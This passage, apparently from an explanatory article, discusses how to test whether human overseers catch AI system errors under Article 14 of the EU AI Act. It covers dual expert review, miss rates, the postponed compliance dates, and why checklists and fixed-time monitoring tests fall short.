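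A second expert should examine every case that the first calls a failure, without knowing what the reviewer decided. If the experts disagree, it is better to report two miss rates, one for the failures that all the experts accept and one that also includes the disputed cases. Adding more experts won't always resolve a disagreement. Definitions of fairness, for example, can conflict, so a decision may be fair by one definition and unfair by another. In such cases, the tester has to choose a definition before the test begins.

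### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include those used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) reproduces its main provisions. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. Overseers should understand what the system can and can't do, stay aware that they may trust it too much, and be able to overrule or stop it. Article 14 doesn't set a maximum miss rate or prescribe a test.

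These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) describes effective oversight as human involvement that has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes", for example by preventing harm. To test oversight against that definition, an organisation would have to compare outcomes with and without the overseer, counting both the errors the overseer caught and the sound decisions they wrongly overruled.

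In 2025 European and international bodies were still developing standards for testing compliance. Langer and colleagues expect methods to range from checklists to experiments. A checklist might cover whether the overseer has been trained and whether the system has a stop button. It is easy to complete, but an overseer who misses most failures could satisfy every item. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) proposes general conditions for effectiveness, which could improve a checklist but wouldn't show how many errors a particular overseer misses. In 2026 Gaube and colleagues still listed how to evaluate oversight as an open question.

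Langer and colleagues describe experiments in which overseers would monitor a system for a set time to see whether they detect its errors. A fixed time is a poor basis for such a test. If a reviewer checks 480 decisions in a day and one in 1,000 is wrong, there is a 62% chance that the day contains no errors, in which case the reviewer would pass regardless of their miss rate. A useful standard would specify how many failures the overseer must face, what kinds, and how often. It would also need to specify when to repeat the test, since Langer and colleagues note that nobody has settled whether a software update or a change of staff should require a new one. They warn that without concrete standards, almost any form of oversight could count as compliant.
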